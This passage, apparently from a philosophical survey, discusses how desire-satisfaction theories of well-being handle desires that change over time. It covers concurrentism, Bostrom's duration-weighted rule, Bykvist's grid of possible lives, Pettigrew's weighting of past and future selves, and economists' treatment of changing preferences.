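Concurrentism, the matching view about well-being, holds that satisfying a desire benefits a person only if the desire and its object exist at the same time. Heathwood's theory is concurrentist. On this view, keeping the house would do nothing for Tom's sister, because she no longer wants it kept. Bricker's man who is disgusted in old age by the goals of his youth did benefit from achieving them, because he wanted them then. His later disgust is about something already over, so it cannot make his life worse, except through how it feels.

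Concurrentism has more trouble with death. Suppose Parfit's donor never loses interest in Venice, and a flood destroys the city after he dies. Parfit thinks it is defensible to say that the man's life went less well than people had believed, because his life's work was in vain. A concurrentist has to deny this, since the man has no desires by the time of the flood. But if the flood came an hour before he died, and he never heard about it, concurrentism would count it as one of the worst things that ever happened to him. It is hard to believe that an hour's difference matters so much. Requiring awareness as well, as Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism does, would avoid this result but bring back the problem of the deceived husband.

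Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, defends a view between concurrentism and its rivals. He starts with two cases. Helen loved singing karaoke at university and didn't care whether she sang well. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants to have sung well at university, and in fact she did. Gary wants at twenty-one to live in Japan one day. During his twenties he loses all interest in this, and his employer sends him there when he is thirty. Choo thinks that Helen benefits and Gary does not. The table shows when each of them benefits on six views.

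| View | Helen | Gary |
|---|---|---|
| People benefit when they have the desire | At fifty | At twenty-one |
| People benefit when they get its object | At university | At thirty |
| People benefit at the later of these two times | At fifty | At thirty |
| People benefit at the two times taken together, but at neither alone | University and fifty, combined | Twenty-one and thirty, combined |
| Concurrentism | Never | Never |
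| Choo's view | At fifty | Never |

Choo supports his view with two principles. The first is that people benefit at a given time only if they have the relevant desire then, since otherwise something could be good for them without appealing to them. The second is that people do not benefit until everything the benefit requires has happened. Under both principles, Helen can benefit at fifty, because she has the desire then and the good singing is already in the past. Gary cannot benefit at any time, because at twenty-one he has not yet got what he wants, and at thirty he no longer wants it.

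Donald Bruckner takes the opposite view of Gary's case in *Present desire satisfaction and past well-being*, arguing that satisfying a past desire now can raise a person's *past* well-being. This need not involve changing the past. A shooting becomes a killing only when the victim dies, perhaps days later, and similarly a later event could make it true that Gary was doing well at twenty-one. Choo replies that, by the same reasoning, if a woman will want in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and will get her wish, she already had a satisfied desire in 1999.

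This reply is effective, but Choo's own view makes some benefits suspiciously easy to obtain. The past is fixed, so anyone who learns what happened can try to want that. If Helen discovered from a recording that she had sung badly but loudly, she could come to wish that she had sung loudly, and the wish would benefit her as soon as she had it. Choo also concedes that not everyone shares his reactions to the two cases.

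He accepts that nothing can benefit people after they die, and suggests that the reasons for carrying out a dead person's wishes do not depend on that person's well-being. Dale Dorsey, for instance, bases them on friendship. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *What we owe the past* thinks preference utilitarians must count the preferences of past people, but finds this version of utilitarianism implausible. The commenter sees mainly practical reasons to respect such preferences, since societies probably run more smoothly when people can expect others to make some effort on their behalf after they die.

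### Fleeting and lasting desires

A theory also has to specify which strength counts when a desire fluctuates. The simplest concurrentist answer is its strength when it is satisfied. Mariqueo-Russell, in *Well-being and the Problem of Unstable Desires*, points out that an enraged driver's desire to shout at another motorist may be far stronger than a novelist's desire, on an ordinary day, to finish a book. On the simple answer, the driver gains more from shouting than the novelist does from finishing. And if the novelist's desire weakens during the last sentence, finishing the book is worth much less than it would have been a minute earlier.

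Heathwood deals with fluctuating desires by treating each desire as lasting only an instant or a very brief interval, so a longer desire is a series of short ones. Mariqueo-Russell objects that this favours activities over achievements. If each interval lasts a second, someone who wants to play a ninety-minute football match has 5,400 satisfied desires by the end of it, while a climber who wants to reach the summit of Everest has one on getting there.

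His alternative is a stability-adjusted theory, which weighs a desire by its average strength over its lifetime and by how long it lasts. Each additional stretch of time adds less weight than the one before, so a weak desire held for forty years does not overwhelm a strong one held for forty days. On this theory, the driver's urge counts for little and the novelist's ambition counts for a good deal.

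This theory seems to imply that people benefit from waiting. If someone wants to go for a run today and can go at any time, they are better off waiting until the evening, because the desire will have lasted longer. Mariqueo-Russell accepts this for desires that leave the timing open. But a thirsty person who delays drinking also prolongs their discomfort, so they don't benefit from waiting. The theory also gives equal weight to a desire that has grown from 1 to 3 in strength and one that has faded from 3 to 1, since both average 2. He thinks people who would rather satisfy the growing desire may be responding to how much better that would feel.

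He leaves open whether satisfying a desire can benefit someone who has already lost it, and either answer is awkward. If it can, the problem of Tom's sister's old wish returns. If it cannot, a fading desire keeps much of its earlier weight until it disappears and then has none, so a person could gain a great deal from getting something they barely want and nothing from getting it a day later.

### Bostrom's rule

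In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom does not require that the desire still exist. He describes two adults, Alice and Bob, who pop into existence, live for two hours and die. Long afterwards, someone has to paint a wall in a single colour. Throughout her life, Alice wanted it to be yellow. Bob wanted it to be blue during his first hour and green during his second. The desires were equally strong and alike in every other relevant way.

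If duration did not matter, the three colours would be equally good, since each satisfies one desire and frustrates two. Bostrom thinks this would be unfair to Alice, because yellow would give her everything she wanted, whereas blue or green would give Bob only half of what he wanted. Treating these outcomes as equal counts Bob for more than Alice merely because he changed his mind. Counting desires also creates a problem if Bob's favourite colour drifted gradually from blue to green. He would then in some sense have had infinitely many desires, which would outnumber those of a thousand people like Alice.

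Bostrom therefore divides each life into one-minute segments and gives the desires of each segment equal weight, other things being equal. Yellow gets 120 units, and blue and green get 60 each. The weight of a desire is proportional to how long the person has it, and the value of an outcome is the sum over all the segments of all the people who want it. If two more people share Bob's history, blue and green have 3 × 60 = 180 units each and yellow loses. (The paper gives 160, which must be a slip.)

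Time counts only when the person is having experiences. Otherwise someone who wanted to be king could fall into a dreamless sleep for many millennia and wake up with a claim that outweighed everyone else's objections. Bostrom is less sure about desires that people have but are not thinking about. He leans towards giving them no weight, and admits that this may tempt some people to conclude that only the quality of experience matters.

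The most awkward case for the rule is Simbad, a sailor who always wanted a burial at sea but decided in his last week that he would rather be buried beside his wife. Bostrom suggests several reasons to respect the later wish. For example, it may be better informed, or Simbad may have wanted a fitting end to his life all along and only changed his view of what that was. But if no such reason applies, Bostrom accepts that someone whose only aim is to satisfy desires should bury Simbad at sea.

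Someone could avoid this conclusion by counting only a person's most recent desire. Bostrom objects that what a distant observer owes Alice would then depend on how fast the observer is moving, because according to special relativity, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which of two distant events happened first. With a fast enough spaceship, the observer could escape the obligation. The same objection applies to any rule that gives weight to present and future desires but not to past ones.

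This argument also applies to concurrentism, which requires a desire and its object to exist at the same time. But it is weaker than it may seem, because observers can disagree about the order of events on Earth only when the events are less than a tenth of a second apart, and that much vagueness is probably acceptable in a moral theory. Bostrom also notes that the argument does not straightforwardly apply to people deciding about their own lives, because they can define past and future from their own position. It is therefore an objection to utilitarians who give priority to other people's latest desires, but not to someone who acts on their own current desires.

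### How a new desire can outvote an old one

Bostrom's rule protects long-standing desires against passing ones, but it can also count against a person's present commitments when a new desire would last many years. Suppose Asha has wanted to be a marine biologist for *p* years, has *r* years left, and will succeed if she tries. Her desire has a strength of 1. A pill would replace it with a desire of strength *s* for another career, in which she would also succeed. Each desire is about her whole career from now on.

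If Asha refuses the pill and becomes a marine biologist, she satisfies a desire that lasts *p* + *r* years. If she takes it, the new desire adds *rs*, but her old one, which she had for *p* years, is frustrated. Subtracting frustrations from satisfactions, the pill is better for her if

*rs* − *p* > *p* + *r*, which means *s* > 1 + 2*p*/*r*.

With *p* = 10 and *r* = 40, the new desire has to be more than 1.5 times as strong as the old one. Bostrom's own formula adds satisfactions without subtracting frustrations, so the condition becomes *s* > 1 + *p*/*r*, and the new desire only has to be more than 1.25 times as strong.

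In the next table, Asha formed her ambition at twenty and will live to seventy. The last column covers a different case, in which she will acquire the new desire whatever she does.

| Age | Years of past desire | Years left | Pill wins if *s* exceeds | Pill wins if only satisfactions count | New desire wins if the change is coming anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2 | 48 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.04 |
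| 30 | 10 | 40 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 45 | 25 | 25 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Future preferences outweigh existing ones most easily when a person is young, because she has held her existing preferences for only a few years and has many years ahead of her. On this calculation, Asha should give up marine biology at twenty-two for a desire less than a tenth stronger, whereas at sixty the new desire would have to be nine times as strong. People tend to think that the young should keep an open mind about careers, but usually because the young are still finding out what suits them. The calculation implies that even a twenty-two-year-old who knew exactly what suited her should take the pill.

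These figures assume that Asha is certain to succeed as a marine biologist. If she has only a 75% chance at thirty, refusing the pill has an expected value of 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 50 = 25, and a new desire somewhat weaker than her present one (above 0.875) is enough to make taking the pill better. If she is bound to fail, any new desire is enough, provided it is satisfied.

Asha's past desires protect her here, which makes it harder to dismiss past desires in general. Hare and the concurrentists do not count the desires she had in her twenties about her later career. On their view, refusing the pill is worth *r* and taking it is worth *rs*, so taking it is better whenever *s* is greater than 1, however long she has wanted to be a marine biologist. Their rule gives the sensible answer about Tom's sister, but it protects Asha less than Bostrom's rule does.

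If only conscious desires count, the pill could have the same effect by making Asha think about her new career twice as often, without making the new desire stronger.

### When the change is coming anyway

Now suppose there is no pill, and Asha knows that at thirty she will lose interest in marine biology and want a different career. Her only choice is which of the two careers to prepare for. Preparing for marine biology is worth *p* − *rs*, and preparing for the new career is worth *rs* − *p*, so preparing for the new career is worth more if *s* > *p*/*r*. In her case, a desire a quarter as strong as her present one is enough.

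Giving present and future desires equal weight may be reasonable if the change is like a change in taste, but it is less reasonable when a person's values change. Parfit discusses Thomas Nagel's example of a young man who values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. If he must give all his present and future desires equal weight, he has to treat his values as if they were mere preferences. He may have to avoid signing petitions that could embarrass his conservative middle-aged self. Parfit thinks it is clearly irrational to give what one now considers worthless the same weight as what one considers justified. If the young man expected to become wiser, he would already have a reason to adopt the later values, but he doesn't expect this.

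The imbalance grows when the future desires belong to other people. Suppose 1,000 townspeople near the end of their lives have each wanted for 50 years that their river never be dammed. That comes to 50,000 person-years of desire. Over the following centuries, 5,000 people will live there for 80 years each, or 400,000 person-years. If these later residents will prefer a lake, their preferences outweigh those of the present residents even if they are only slightly more than an eighth as strong.

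If instead the town can decide what its descendants will want, the calculation is the same as for the pill, with *p* and *r* replaced by the two totals. Raising them to want a lake, and building the dam, is better than raising them to love the river if their desire for the lake would be more than 1 + 100,000/400,000 = 1.25 times as strong as their love of the river would have been. With ten times as many descendants, the figure falls to 1.025. As the future population grows, the present residents' preferences come to hardly matter, and the best policy is to instil whichever desire would be strongest when satisfied, and satisfy it.

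### Ways to resist the sum

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* adapts an example from Arneson that sharpens Rawls's complaint about abandoning attachments. A man loves his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking, and a pill would make him give them all up and happily read about science. If the gain in satisfaction is large enough, adding up satisfaction makes taking the pill the better outcome, even if someone forces him to take it. Adding a moral rule against forcing people to take pills would not explain why taking it is bad *for him*, and a purely personal rule would give others no reason to stop someone from drugging him.

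Discounting future desires reduces their combined weight. At 3% a year, Asha's forty remaining years count as about 23, so the new desire has to be about 1.9 times as strong as the old one, instead of 1.5 times. Discounting also limits the influence of a very long future. Even if Asha lived forever, the new desire would have to be at least 1.6 times as strong. But a strong enough new desire still outweighs the old one, and the discount applies to everything else she will want later. Something she will want in forty years counts for less than a third of its undiscounted weight. Parfit argues that on any plausible theory of self-interest, people should discount future goods because they are uncertain, but not merely because they are remote.

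Bostrom discusses another kind of discounting. People usually want their own future desires to be satisfied, so a later desire gains extra weight because their earlier selves wanted it satisfied. If people care less about their more distant future, this extra weight eventually levels off, but each year they hold the later desire still counts as usual.

Mariqueo-Russell's idea that each additional year should add less weight has a similar effect to discounting, without favouring the present. If time stops adding weight after ten years, then for anyone who has held the old desire for at least ten years and has at least ten years left, the new desire must be more than twice as strong. This protects Asha better at thirty (a threshold of 2 instead of 1.5) but much worse at sixty (2 instead of 9), and at twenty-two her old desire is still easy to outweigh.

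A theory could also count only present desires. Asha then has every reason to refuse the pill, since she wants to be a marine biologist, but only for as long as she has that desire. If somebody slips the pill into her drink, she will have just as good a reason to pursue the new career, and her desires at that point will give her no reason to wish she still had the old one. The rule also has familiar trouble explaining why people should save for old age. Parfit's defence of giving priority to the present is most convincing for values and ideals, where the person thinks the later view is mistaken, and less so for a simple change in what someone enjoys.

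The most direct answer is not to count the desire the pill creates as a reason to take it, as on the reactive view. One variant counts only desires that already exist, and another counts only those that will exist whatever the person chooses. Asha has already spent ten years wanting to be a marine biologist, so on the second variant refusing the pill is worth +10 and taking it −10, however strong the new desire would be. The essay on replaceability defends this general approach. If Arneson's man does not take the pill, he will never have the attitudes that would favour it, so nobody ignores his wishes by leaving him as he is.

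A more moderate variant gives some credit for created desires but requires the gain to pass a threshold. This blocks the pill when the new desire is only slightly stronger. The essay rejects this compromise because a large enough gain would still justify replacing everything the man cares about. *Absent Desires* (Toby Handfield, 2011) proposes instead that having a satisfied desire is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as lacking that desire. Creating a desire and satisfying it then no longer automatically counts as a gain. But if this makes the two lives as a whole impossible to compare, there is also no ground for saying that someone who slips Asha the pill has made her life worse.

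None of this helps when the change is inevitable. Nagel's young man will have his later values whatever he does, so the second variant has to count them in full. The first variant leaves them out, but also leaves out every other desire he has yet to acquire, including those he would gladly provide for. If he wants to resist becoming respectable without neglecting the rest of his future, he has to claim that security and status are less worth wanting than what he values now, and a theory based only on the strength and timing of preferences cannot support that claim.

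## Choices that change the preferences used to judge them

Asha can weigh a settled ambition against the desire that the pill would create. Other people have to choose before they have a settled preference, and their choice then determines what they will prefer. The philosopher in Bykvist's example will be glad whether they choose Oxford or Sweden, while the person considering marriage will regret either choice. Neither can decide by asking which life they will prefer. Caspar Hare (not R. M. Hare) and Brian Hedden call choices like the philosopher's self-reinforcing and those like the marriage choice self-frustrating.

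### Bykvist's grid

Bykvist sets out such choices in a grid. Each row gives the attitudes a person would have if they led a particular life, and each column gives the attitudes to one of the lives. A positive number means that the person favours the life, a negative number that they disfavour it, and zero that they are neutral. These numbers fit the career choice:

| Life the person leads | Attitude to Oxford | Attitude to Sweden |
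|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 0 | −2 |
| Sweden | 6 | 8 |

And these fit the marriage choice:

| Life the person leads | Attitude to being married | Attitude to being single |
|---|---|---|
| Married | −2 | 0 |
| Single | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist assumes that the attitudes concern whole lives and stay the same throughout a given life, and that all the lives are equally long. These assumptions set aside questions about timing and duration, leaving only the conflict between possible lives. Bykvist also assumes that the attitudes are already informed, rational and autonomous.

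Favouring something involves more than preferring it to its absence. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but are neutral about an ordinary hour without one. If this preference alone made such hours good for them, they could improve their lives by acquiring more desires not to have headaches and then satisfying them.

### How two plausible principles conflict

Suppose Ines can stay on her family's farm or move to the city to act. Staying would make her hard to please. She would be neutral about the farm and would dislike the thought of the city. Moving would make her enthusiastic about nearly everything, so she would love her life in the city but think even more highly of life on the farm. Her attitudes have the numbers of Bykvist's fourth case:

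| Life Ines leads | Attitude to the farm | Attitude to the city |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | 0 | −2 |
| City | 8 | 6 |

One natural principle is that a life is good for someone if and only if they would favour it while leading it. Ines would favour life in the city if she led it, but would not favour life on the farm if she led that, so only the city life is good for her. A life that is not good for her cannot be better for her than one that is, so the farm life is not better for her than the city life.

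Another natural principle, which Bykvist calls Dominance, is that one life is better for someone than another if they would prefer it whichever of the two they led. Ines would prefer the farm whether she lived there (0 to −2) or in the city (8 to 6). So by Dominance the farm is better for her, which contradicts the previous result.

The argument does not depend on comparing numbers from different rows, so it works even if nobody can say whether one possible Ines feels more strongly than another. It also applies to hybrid theories that let preferences break ties, provided the two lives are equally worthwhile.

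### Repairs that fail

Correcting Ines's preferences will not help, because informed preferences can still depend on the character that each life gives her. Another proposal is that a life is good or bad only relative to a set of attitudes. Neither life is good for Ines relative to the attitudes she would have on the farm, while both are good relative to the attitudes she would have in the city. The farm is better relative to either set. These statements are consistent, but Ines wants to know which life is good for her, and she already knew what her attitudes would be.

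A theorist could instead rely on the preferences that people actually have. If these are the preferences they have in the life they end up leading, then Oxford is better for the philosopher if they go to Oxford, and Sweden is better if they go to Sweden. The philosopher would have to know where they were going to go before they could work out where they ought to go, and by then they would have nothing left to decide. In the marriage case, being married would be better for a single person but would stop being better once they married.

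One could try to avoid this by requiring only that a choice still look best once the person has made it. Both careers pass this test, but neither marrying nor staying single does. Actualism provides a stable standard by judging every possible life by the preferences the person has in their actual life. But it implies that people would have benefited from things they would not have wanted, and it cannot compare two lives that a child who was never conceived might have led.

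Economists may prefer to keep Dominance and only compare lives, without the idea of a life that is good or bad in itself. Such a theory must count two lives as equally good if a person would be indifferent between them whichever one they led, even if the person would hate leading one and love leading the other. For example, they might detest both lives if they led the first (−20 for each) and love both if they led the second (+20 for each).

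Dominance also leads to circles when there are three lives:

| Life the person leads | Their ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Life 1 | Life 3, life 1, life 2 |
| Life 2 | Life 1, life 2, life 3 |
| Life 3 | Life 2, life 3, life 1 |

In both life 1 and life 2, the person prefers life 1, so life 1 is better than life 2. In both life 2 and life 3, they prefer life 2, so life 2 is better than life 3. In both life 3 and life 1, they prefer life 3, so life 3 is better than life 1. Each life is therefore worse than one of the others, even though the person's ranking of the three lives is coherent within each life.

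Another approach is to add up each column, so that the preferences of all of a person's possible selves count in evaluating every life. This lets irrelevant lives affect the result. Suppose someone would rate life 1 at 0 (neutral) and life 2 at 20, whichever of the two they led. Life 2 then has the higher total, 40 to 0. Now add a third life in which they would rate life 1 at 50 and life 2 at 5. The totals become 50 for life 1 and 45 for life 2, so life 1 now ranks higher, even though neither life has changed.

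Bykvist also considers subtracting for regret. If a person favours their own life at 20 but would have favoured another at 100, the simplest version subtracts the difference of 80 from 20 and scores their life at −60. A life they favour then counts as bad merely because they can imagine a better one, which may not have been possible. Painful regret matters, but a person's attitude to their life as a whole already reflects it.

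### Comparing each self's view of its own life

Bykvist responds by rejecting Dominance. To compare two lives, we should ask how much the person would favour each while leading it. Only the numbers on the grid's top-left to bottom-right diagonal count. In the career case these are 0 for Oxford and 8 for Sweden, so the philosopher should become a fiddler. In the marriage case they are −2 and 6, so it is better to stay single. For Ines they are 0 and 6, so the city is better, although she would always rank the farm above it.

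In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) imagines a cafeteria that offers two set menus. On the first, people take a pill that makes them love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and then they get the sorbet. On the second, they take a pill that makes them hate both, though the chocolate slightly less, and then they get the chocolate. Whichever menu people choose, they will prefer the chocolate, but the sorbet menu is clearly better because the people who choose it will love what they eat.

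The rule sometimes requires us to compare how strongly different possible selves feel. We don't need to do this in the three cases above, because in each the person would favour one life and not the other. But many people would be fairly happy in either of two careers, and then we have to compare strengths of, say, 6 and 8. Bykvist replies that we make such comparisons all the time, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He also suggests measuring how much someone favours a life by how strongly they prefer it to something they are neutral about, but he admits that we would still have to compare the strength of two selves' preferences. Anyone who wants to trade off the interests of different possible selves has the same difficulty.

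A more serious problem is that the rule gives no weight to a person's current attitudes unless the person will keep them after the choice. If two lives differ only in how enthusiastic they would make someone, then on this rule the more enthusiastic life is better, however much the person now dislikes the thought of becoming like that. This conflict does not arise in the grid because Bykvist assumes that attitudes stay the same throughout a life. He says explicitly that his theory does not cover conflicts over time or the creation of new preferences.

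### Preferences about which preferences to have

People care about what sort of person they become. In *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, Alex Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences from extended ones to account for this. Limited preferences rank situations on the assumption that the person's tastes and values stay the same. Extended preferences rank combinations of a situation with a set of tastes and values. For example, an artist may have an extended preference for being a struggling artist who cares about art over being a successful banker who cares about banking.

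Voorhoeve thinks that a preference-satisfaction theory should use extended preferences. Someone committed to a friend enjoys the friend's company, but also wants to go on caring about the friend and does something about it if the feeling fades. A person who did not mind which preferences they had, or who minded only how easy those preferences were to satisfy, could not have such commitments.

The distinction also weakens the ice cream argument. People who take the sorbet menu would prefer chocolate to sorbet given their current tastes, but this is a limited preference. They probably would not prefer to have taken the other pill and eaten chocolate they hated. Their extended preferences favour the sorbet menu, as would those of anyone who took the other menu, as long as they care about enjoying dessert. So if Dominance concerns extended preferences, the example gives no reason to reject it.

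Bykvist's grid concerns whole lives, including the attitudes in them. So if Ines prefers the farm while living in the city, she must prefer a farm life that she would have felt little enthusiasm for while living it. The most likely reason is an ideal, such as a belief that the family should keep its land. But if she thinks the land matters more than how she feels about it, the city is no longer obviously better for her. The diagonal rule gives the most plausible results when people care mainly about liking their lives, and in those cases their extended preferences may agree with it anyway.

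Extended preferences do not solve the whole problem, because they can change too. Voorhoeve measures them on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the combination a person considers best and 0 is the one they consider worst. Suppose the artist rates a life as a struggling artist at 0.8, meaning they would be indifferent between that life and a gamble with an 80% chance of their best combination and a 20% chance of their worst. They rate becoming a successful banker with a banker's values at only 0.3. But if they did become a banker, without coercion or manipulation, they would rate that life at 1.

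If we judge each life by the preferences the person has while leading it, which is in effect the diagonal rule, becoming a banker raises the artist's welfare from 0.8 to 1. The artist disagrees, and the measure gives no weight to their wish to remain someone who cares about art. If we use the artist's present preferences throughout, banking scores 0.3 and they should remain an artist. But if they become a banker anyway, we would have to say that returning to art would improve their life, by standards they no longer accept.

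Voorhoeve doubts that a compromise would do better. Suppose we weight each set of preferences by how long the person holds it, and the artist becomes a banker after thirty years. Evening classes in art appreciation might then count as good for someone who has been a banker for ten years and sees no point in them. Voorhoeve concludes that public policy should use a list of widely recognised goods, including whatever helps people keep or develop the values they want to have.

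His figures also depend on a choice of scale. If everyone's best combination is set at 1, a banker who achieves all of his modest ambitions does as well as an artist who achieves something magnificent. If the banker's best life deserved only 0.7 on the artist's scale, the diagonal rule would favour art. Bykvist's scale, which starts from what a person is neutral about, could also give a different result.

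### Weighing past, present and future selves

Pettigrew accepts a compromise between the values of a person's past, present and future selves. He compares the person to an organisation whose members are these selves and whose chief executive is the present self. The present self should use its own beliefs about what will happen, but should value each outcome by a weighted average of the values that all the selves give it.

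In one of his examples, Aneri can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She currently values conformity only a little more than self-direction, and police work offers so little room for self-direction that she would find it frustrating. But she knows that training for the police would probably make her value conformity more. Suppose the selves in each life value it as follows:

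| Life | Past self | Present self | Future self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If all three selves have equal weight, police work scores (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3, and conservation scores 6. If the future self has weight *w*, police work scores 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w* = 2 + 16*w*, which is more than 6 if *w* is greater than 1/4. If police work would suit Aneri's new values only slightly better than conservation suits her present ones, at 7 instead of 18, *w* has to be greater than 4/5 for police work to score higher.

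The diagonal rule in effect gives all the weight to the future self, while Voorhoeve's other method gives it all to the present self. With the artist's figures and the same weights in both lives, banking is the better choice if the future self gets more than 5/7 of the weight. The main question is therefore how to set the weights.

Pettigrew bases the weights given to past and future selves on how closely they are connected to the present self, an idea he takes from Parfit. A past self may deserve weight because the present self has benefited from its sacrifices. A future self may deserve less because it will share fewer of the present self's memories and beliefs, or because it will have different values. Parfit's example is a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and arranges to give them to the peasants. He makes his wife promise not to let him cancel the gift, even if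 he later asks her to. Parfit thinks she should refuse if he asks after he has grown older and become conservative. The reason may be that he is no longer, in an important sense, the person she made the promise to.

Giving less weight to selves with different values protects people from some extreme conversions. Pettigrew says that the more strongly a future self opposes the present self's values, the less weight it will have, and that the two effects balance out. But whether they balance depends on how fast the weight falls. If Aneri's future self valued police work at 102 instead of 18, its weight would have to fall below 1/25 to keep her in conservation. If the weight fell more slowly than the enthusiasm grew, a sufficiently fanatical future self could still determine the choice.

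Pettigrew agrees with Bykvist that a self should judge only the life it is in. In one of his examples, Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had. On Pettigrew's theory, she should compare how much she would value having written the novel, if she wrote it, with how much she would value not having written it, if she didn't. He leaves her wishes about the other life out of the calculation.

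The same point applies to choices that people will be glad they made. Pettigrew imagines choosing between a bleak novel and a frothy one. He is indifferent between them now and will be glad to have read whichever he reads, but the bleak one will lower his spirits and the frothy one will lift them, so he should read the frothy one. Likewise, the philosopher will be glad to have chosen either career, but one may still be much better.

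Averaging also has a technical problem, because the result can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose Maura and Noni are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home, and both give staying at home a value of 0. Maura would value a film about the president at 3 and a political drama at −5, and is 75% sure it is about the president. Noni has the opposite tastes, and is 75% sure it is a drama. Each of them expects to value going at (0.75 × 3) − (0.25 × 5) = 1, so they seem to agree that they should go. But if we average their values for each kind of film first, both kinds score (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and they should stay at home. Pettigrew shows that the same problem can arise with one person's successive selves, as their beliefs and values change, though he thinks his theory can deal with it.

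### When people cannot know what they are choosing

Aneri has read psychological research on how people's values adapt to their jobs, but people facing some other choices have much less information. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know what some experiences are like until they have had them. She calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person cares about. Becoming a parent may be an experience of both kinds. If so, prospective parents cannot imagine what their lives would be like, and cannot simply rely on what they value now.

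This is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the diagonal rule, or an average of past and future values, to make a decision. It is not an objection to Bykvist's claim about which life is better, since that claim can be true even if nobody is in a position to know it.

One response, from Pettigrew, is to treat uncertainty about a person's future values like any other uncertainty, by including those values in the description of each possible outcome. Suppose someone values a childless life at 4 and always will, and values life as a parent at 2. They think that if they became a parent, there is a 70% chance they would come to value that life at 9 and a 30% chance they would value it at −4. The expected value of parenthood for their future self is 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 4 = 5.1. If their future self has weight *w* and their other selves share the remaining 1 − *w*, becoming a parent is better when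 2(1 − *w*) + 5.1*w* > 4, which requires *w* to be more than about 0.65.

The probabilities probably have to come from what other parents say. Paul objects that people who decide this way are no longer deciding from their own point of view, and so are not choosing authentically. Paul suggests that they might instead ask whether they want to discover what the new life, and the new self, would be like. Such curiosity is a good reason to try a new fruit, but it seems a weaker reason to have a child. It also gives no guidance to people who are equally curious about both lives.

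Parents' reports raise a further problem, because becoming parents may have changed the values by which they judge parenthood. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses a similar worry raised by Cass Sunstein and Paul. If a nudge is legitimate whenever people later approve of it, a nudge can pass the test by changing their values so that they approve. Pettigrew's theory avoids relying on later approval alone, but only if the person making the decision can justify the weights.

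### Can economists keep tastes fixed?

Economists have the same problem on a larger scale when they use people's preferences to judge policies that alter them. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, compares this to measuring tables with a rod whose length depends on the table. He thinks this is why so many economists have insisted on treating preferences as fixed.

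George Stigler and Gary Becker took this approach furthest in their 1977 article *De gustibus non est disputandum*. They proposed that everyone has the same underlying preferences, that these never change, and that apparent changes of taste are changes in people's circumstances or skills. Someone who listens to a lot of music, for example, becomes better at appreciating it, so each further hour gives them more of what they wanted all along. They thought that economists who explain behaviour by a change in taste have not really explained anything.

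On this approach, the philosopher and the fiddler have the same basic wants, such as enjoyment and esteem, and have learned to satisfy them in different ways. The better career is the one that satisfies those wants more fully. This is reasonable if choosing between the careers is like choosing whether to learn to like fish or steak. Voorhoeve makes the same point about a hedonist whose taste in food changes but whose stable preference for pleasure provides a standard for comparing the meals.

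The idea that a deeper, unchanging want lies behind both choices is much less plausible for someone like the struggling artist, who does not regard art and banking as two ways to get the same thing. An economist can always describe the artist's behaviour as if it served such a want. But the artist could sincerely deny that this is what they want from life, and the point of the theory was supposed to be respecting people's own preferences. In the marriage case, the economist could say that exacting standards make a person worse at getting satisfaction from marriage. That would imply that raising one's standards is merely a loss of skill, which the person with the higher standards is unlikely to accept.

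### Improvements that do not go in circles

Von Weizsäcker lets preferences change but assumes that they lean towards the status quo. On this assumption, someone who lives in Berlin but would prefer to live in Paris will still prefer Paris to Berlin after moving there and getting used to it. In general, if a person used to *x* prefers *y* to *x*, they will still prefer *y* to *x* after getting used to *y*. Fixed preferences also meet this condition. Von Weizsäcker calls preferences that meet it adaptive, but philosophers usually reserve that term for preferences formed in response to a narrow set of options.

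The career case meets the condition. Neither the philosopher nor the fiddler prefers the other's life, so neither switches to a life they then regret. The marriage case violates it, because a single person prefers marriage but stops preferring it after marrying. If this person always moved to the life they preferred, they would marry and divorce forever, and every step would count as an improvement.

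Von Weizsäcker calls a series of changes an improvement sequence if, at each step, the person prefers the new situation to the one they are used to. His main theorem is that when preferences favour the status quo and satisfy some further assumptions, improvement sequences never return to where they began.

A simplified version of his proof shows why. Write *U*(*x*; *y*) for how much a person values *x* when they are used to *y*, and suppose that people value each thing most when they are used to it. If moving from *A* to *B* and then from *B* to *C* are both improvements,

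*U*(*A*; *A*) < *U*(*B*; *A*) ≤ *U*(*B*; *B*) < *U*(*C*; *B*) ≤ *U*(*C*; *C*).

The strict inequalities hold because each move is an improvement, and the others hold because getting used to something never makes people value it less. For example, the five values might be 5, 6, 8, 9 and 11. Returning from *C* to *A* cannot be an improvement, because *A* is worth at most 5 and *C* is now worth 11. Bykvist's diagonal contains the values of *A*, *B* and *C* to someone used to them, so each improvement takes the person to a life that is better by his rule.

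This version of the proof compares the strength of a person's preferences before and after they change. The main theorem uses only rankings, but it assumes that preferences vary continuously, that people prefer having more of everything, and that the ranking of goods can shift only in restricted ways. Without such assumptions the result can fail. Von Weizsäcker gives an example with three bundles of goods in which every pair meets his condition, but a person can still move from *A* to *B* to *C* and back to *A*, with each move an improvement. This example has the same structure as Bykvist's circle of three lives.

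This limits what the theorem can show about careers and marriages. People can buy slightly more bread and slightly less wine, but they often have to choose between a few very different lives. It is also unclear what having more of everything would mean for a marriage.

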